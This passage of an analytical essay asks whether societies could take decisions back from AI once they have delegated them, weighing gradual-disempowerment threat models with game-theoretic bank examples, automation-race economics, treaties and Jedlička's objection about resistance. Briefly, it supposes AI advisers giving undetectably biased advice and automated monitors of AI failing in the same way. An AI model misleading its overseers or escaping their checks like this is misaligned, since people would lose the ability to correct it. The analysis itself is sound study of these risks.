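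If they restored all 10 each time, the collapse would never come. The argument therefore depends on whether societies recover fully between crises, and Kasirzadeh does not try to measure this or to set the critical threshold. Her account also treats the collapse, rather than delegation, as irreversible. A collapse might break the AI systems too, forcing people to take tasks back whether or not they were ready.

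### Competition as a lock

The third premise can hold without AI failing or democracy being lost. Suppose two banks have replaced their loan officers with software. Each would earn 10 a year if it faced neither of two costs. Going back to loan officers would cost either bank 4 a year. But the software refuses loans to too many creditworthy shopkeepers, and the damage to the local economy costs each bank 3 a year for every bank that uses the software.

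| | Bank B keeps the software | Bank B returns to officers |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A keeps the software** | A earns 4, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 3 |
| **Bank A returns to officers** | A earns 3, B earns 7 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Both banks would prefer a joint return, since each would earn 6 instead of 4. But if Bank B keeps the software, Bank A earns 4 by keeping it and 3 by returning. If Bank B returns, Bank A earns 7 by keeping the software and 6 by returning. Bank A therefore keeps the software whatever Bank B does, and the same is true of Bank B. A bank that returns pays the full cost of 4 but gets only half of the benefit.

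The problem becomes much easier if both banks share the cost of a data service that the software needs, and a bank using the software alone would have to pay 2 more. A bank that keeps the software while its rival returns would then earn 5 instead of 7, less than the 6 it would earn by returning too. Neither bank will go first, but each will return if it is sure that the other will, so agreeing on a date would be enough, as it was for Swedish drivers. In the original table, such an agreement would fail because each bank would gain by breaking it.

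Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, analyze a similar problem among firms deciding how much to automate. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces sales for every firm in the industry. A firm that automates a task gets the whole saving but bears only its share of the lost sales. In their illustration, AI does a task for 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and new jobs or state support replace 30% of lost pay. Automating a task then saves the firm 70% of a wage and reduces the industry's sales by 35% of a wage. A firm with no rivals would bear the full 35%, while one of ten equal firms would bear only 3.5%.

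When there are very many firms, they automate twice as many tasks as would maximize their combined profits. Better AI makes the problem worse, because each firm hopes to take customers from the others, and these gains cancel out when all of them try. Among the policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem. A basic income would support workers but would not change firms' reasons for automating.

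The model covers the decision to adopt AI, not the decision to give it up. If it included the cost of recruiting and training people again, firms would have another reason to keep using AI. But the trap disappears if workers who lose their jobs soon find others that pay as well. Also, few firms had cut jobs because of AI by early 2026.

The conclusion that voluntary agreements fail also depends on the firms deciding only once. Two banks that face the same choice every year can punish each other for breaking an agreement. If they agree to return and Bank A breaks the agreement, it earns 7 instead of 6 in the first year. If Bank B then goes back to software as well, Bank A earns 4 instead of 6 in every later year. Bank A would therefore do better to keep the agreement unless it cared very little about future earnings. This threat works only if Bank B can see what Bank A is doing, and an agreement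 is harder to sustain among dozens of banks. Competition law might also forbid it.

### Regulation within and between countries

A regulator can end the race between the two banks by charging each 2 a year for using the software. Depending on what its rival does, a bank would then earn 2 or 5 by keeping the software and 3 or 6 by giving it up. Both banks would give it up, and neither would pay the charge.

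American child labour laws show that it matters whether states or the national government make the rule. In the early twentieth century, states that restricted child labour worried that their factories would lose business to states that allowed it. Congress passed a national law in 1916, but the Supreme Court struck it down two years later. In 1938 Congress passed a national ban that lasted, and the court upheld it in 1941. By then fewer children were working, partly because of new machines and compulsory schooling, so the law probably confirmed a change already under way.

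Between countries, no authority can impose such a charge. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing the income that AI generates, but they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind those that don't. The countries where people have the least influence might then have the most powerful economies. Christiano likewise expects that states that tried to slow down would soon fall behind economically and militarily.

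Countries have sometimes ended such races by treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led them to phase out most of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. It barred members from trading those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out less attractive, and industry developed substitutes. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the main naval powers, but Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits collapsed.

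A treaty to return decisions to people would lack some of the Montreal Protocol's advantages. Human work would have to replace AI, and it might be much more expensive. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether an official had made a decision or had signed what a program recommended. In military matters, a country might fear losing a war if it returned decisions to people and its rivals did not, and no trade penalty could outweigh that risk. A treaty limited to a few visible uses, such as weapons that fire without a human order, might be easier to agree on than a general one, though inspectors would still find it hard to check the software.

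### Jedlička's objection

Jedlička criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that makes the risk worse, which he thinks leaves out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In their scenarios, lost jobs weaken democracy, and weaker democracy leads to more lost jobs. He argues that a realistic account would also include feedback that slows AI down, because lost jobs provoke strikes, elections and laws against it.

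He blames this omission on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. They may change their minds once they see what is on the other side.

How people interpret AI could therefore matter as much as what it does. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička suggests that a forecast about AI could instead prevent what it predicts, because if enough people come to believe that AI will take away their influence, they may organise against it. He uses the term "social singularity" for this kind of sudden change in society, which people's expectation of very advanced AI could cause before anyone builds it.

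He also expects conflict between blocs that gain from AI and blocs that lose from it, and perhaps between countries. His historical examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers of the Swing Riots, who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. His recent examples include hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to corrupt AI training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters.

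Finally, he argues that countries will not all follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly. He expects AI to spread at different speeds in these places, which makes the "global and permanent" loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe less likely. People's attachment to chatbots adds uncertainty, since some users will defend AI and others will resent its influence over their lives.

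The historical examples give this argument some support. The Luddites failed, and the government sent soldiers against them. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the Swing Riots the most successful machine-breaking movement of the century, because many farmers did not bring their threshing machines back for years. But threshing by hand was still ordinary winter work that plenty of people needed, and machines eventually did most of the threshing.

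The screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI because the studios needed writers. This example fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues as well as it fits Jedlička's. The workers could resist while they were hard to replace, but a strike ten years later might have achieved much less.

Both accounts that Jedlička criticises discuss resistance. Kulveit and colleagues consider strikes, protest and revolution, and argue that each would lose force. Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance and governments that respond with more of it. Jedlička is right that resistance rarely succeeds in these accounts, but the arguments for this are stronger than he allows. Resistance could change the course of events while firms and states still need people, but the same resistance might fail once they don't.

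A country that kept its loan officers while others delegated would preserve the skill, and the others could learn from it later. It would also give researchers the comparison they need to trace harm to delegation. But in the meantime it would have to survive the competition described in the third premise, and Jedlička does not show that it could.

He concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any unrest interrupts them, and that people may have overestimated how well societies correct themselves because only the societies that succeeded are around to be studied. His objection is persuasive against the claim that society will probably slide smoothly into disempowerment. It has less force against the narrower claim that people who wait too long to resist may be unable to go back.

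### Why AI may be harder to reverse

In most of the historical cases, people who reversed a change relied on something that had not changed. Britain had spare gas-fired power stations when it gave up coal. The US Navy began teaching celestial navigation again while merchant officers were still learning it. If many industries delegate to AI in the same decades, each loses this kind of support. A government that wanted to restore fifty professions would need teachers for all of them at once, even if there were many unemployed people to train.

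Returning one profession to humans might also achieve little by itself. A loan officer in 1990 could telephone a borrower's accountant or ask someone at the credit agency. If AI does those jobs, the officer will mostly read the output of AI systems.

Earlier machines also left people in charge of judging the machine. A calculator does arithmetic, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that someone still has to know which sum to do. Dutch officials could decide whether voting machines were safe enough because using them had not weakened anyone's ability to think about elections. AI can increasingly both do a task and judge how well it is done. A bank that uses AI to approve loans, audit the approvals and write the report for its directors may have nobody left who can judge the lending independently.

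People who wanted to reverse delegation might also depend on AI. A minister planning to bring back loan officers would probably use it to estimate the cost, draft the law and answer objections from the banks. Good advice would make a difficult return easier to plan, but biased advice would be a disadvantage if nobody could tell it was biased. The minister could ask several models from different companies, but they might share the same faults because developers train them on similar data. Christiano similarly worries that people would need automated systems to detect harmful AI, and that those systems could go wrong in the same way.

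### Why AI may be easier to reverse

Software is easier to withdraw than a power station or a railway. A company that rents out an AI model can switch it off for every customer on the same day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, some stopped within days. However, if anyone can download a model, its developer cannot recall the copies. Even when a model can be withdrawn quickly, people can take over its task only if some of them are ready to do it.

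AI might also help people relearn the skills. It can produce any number of practice cases and comment on each attempt, so one experienced officer could supervise more beginners. In the earlier example with five remaining officers, teaching ten people at a time instead of four would cut the time to reach 10,000 from 9.4 years to 6.3. Nobody has shown that AI can do this for a skill that depends on judgement. In the Turkish school experiment, even the AI tutor that gave hints did not improve exam results.

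The cost of replacing software may be falling fastest. In July 2026 developers reportedly used AI to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days. Writing that much code, more than 535,000 lines, would normally take a team of programmers many months at least. Bun had a large set of automated tests that its developers could use to check whether the new code did the same things as the old, but few old government or banking systems have tests that thorough.

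If software becomes cheap to rewrite, that could also remove an obstacle to taking tasks back from AI. AI might need only weeks to trace which of a bank's other systems use the lending software's decisions, and to write tools that let loan officers work with those systems. Because the bank would be relying on AI to plan how to work without it, the bank would need at least a few employees who understood its lending well enough to check the plan.
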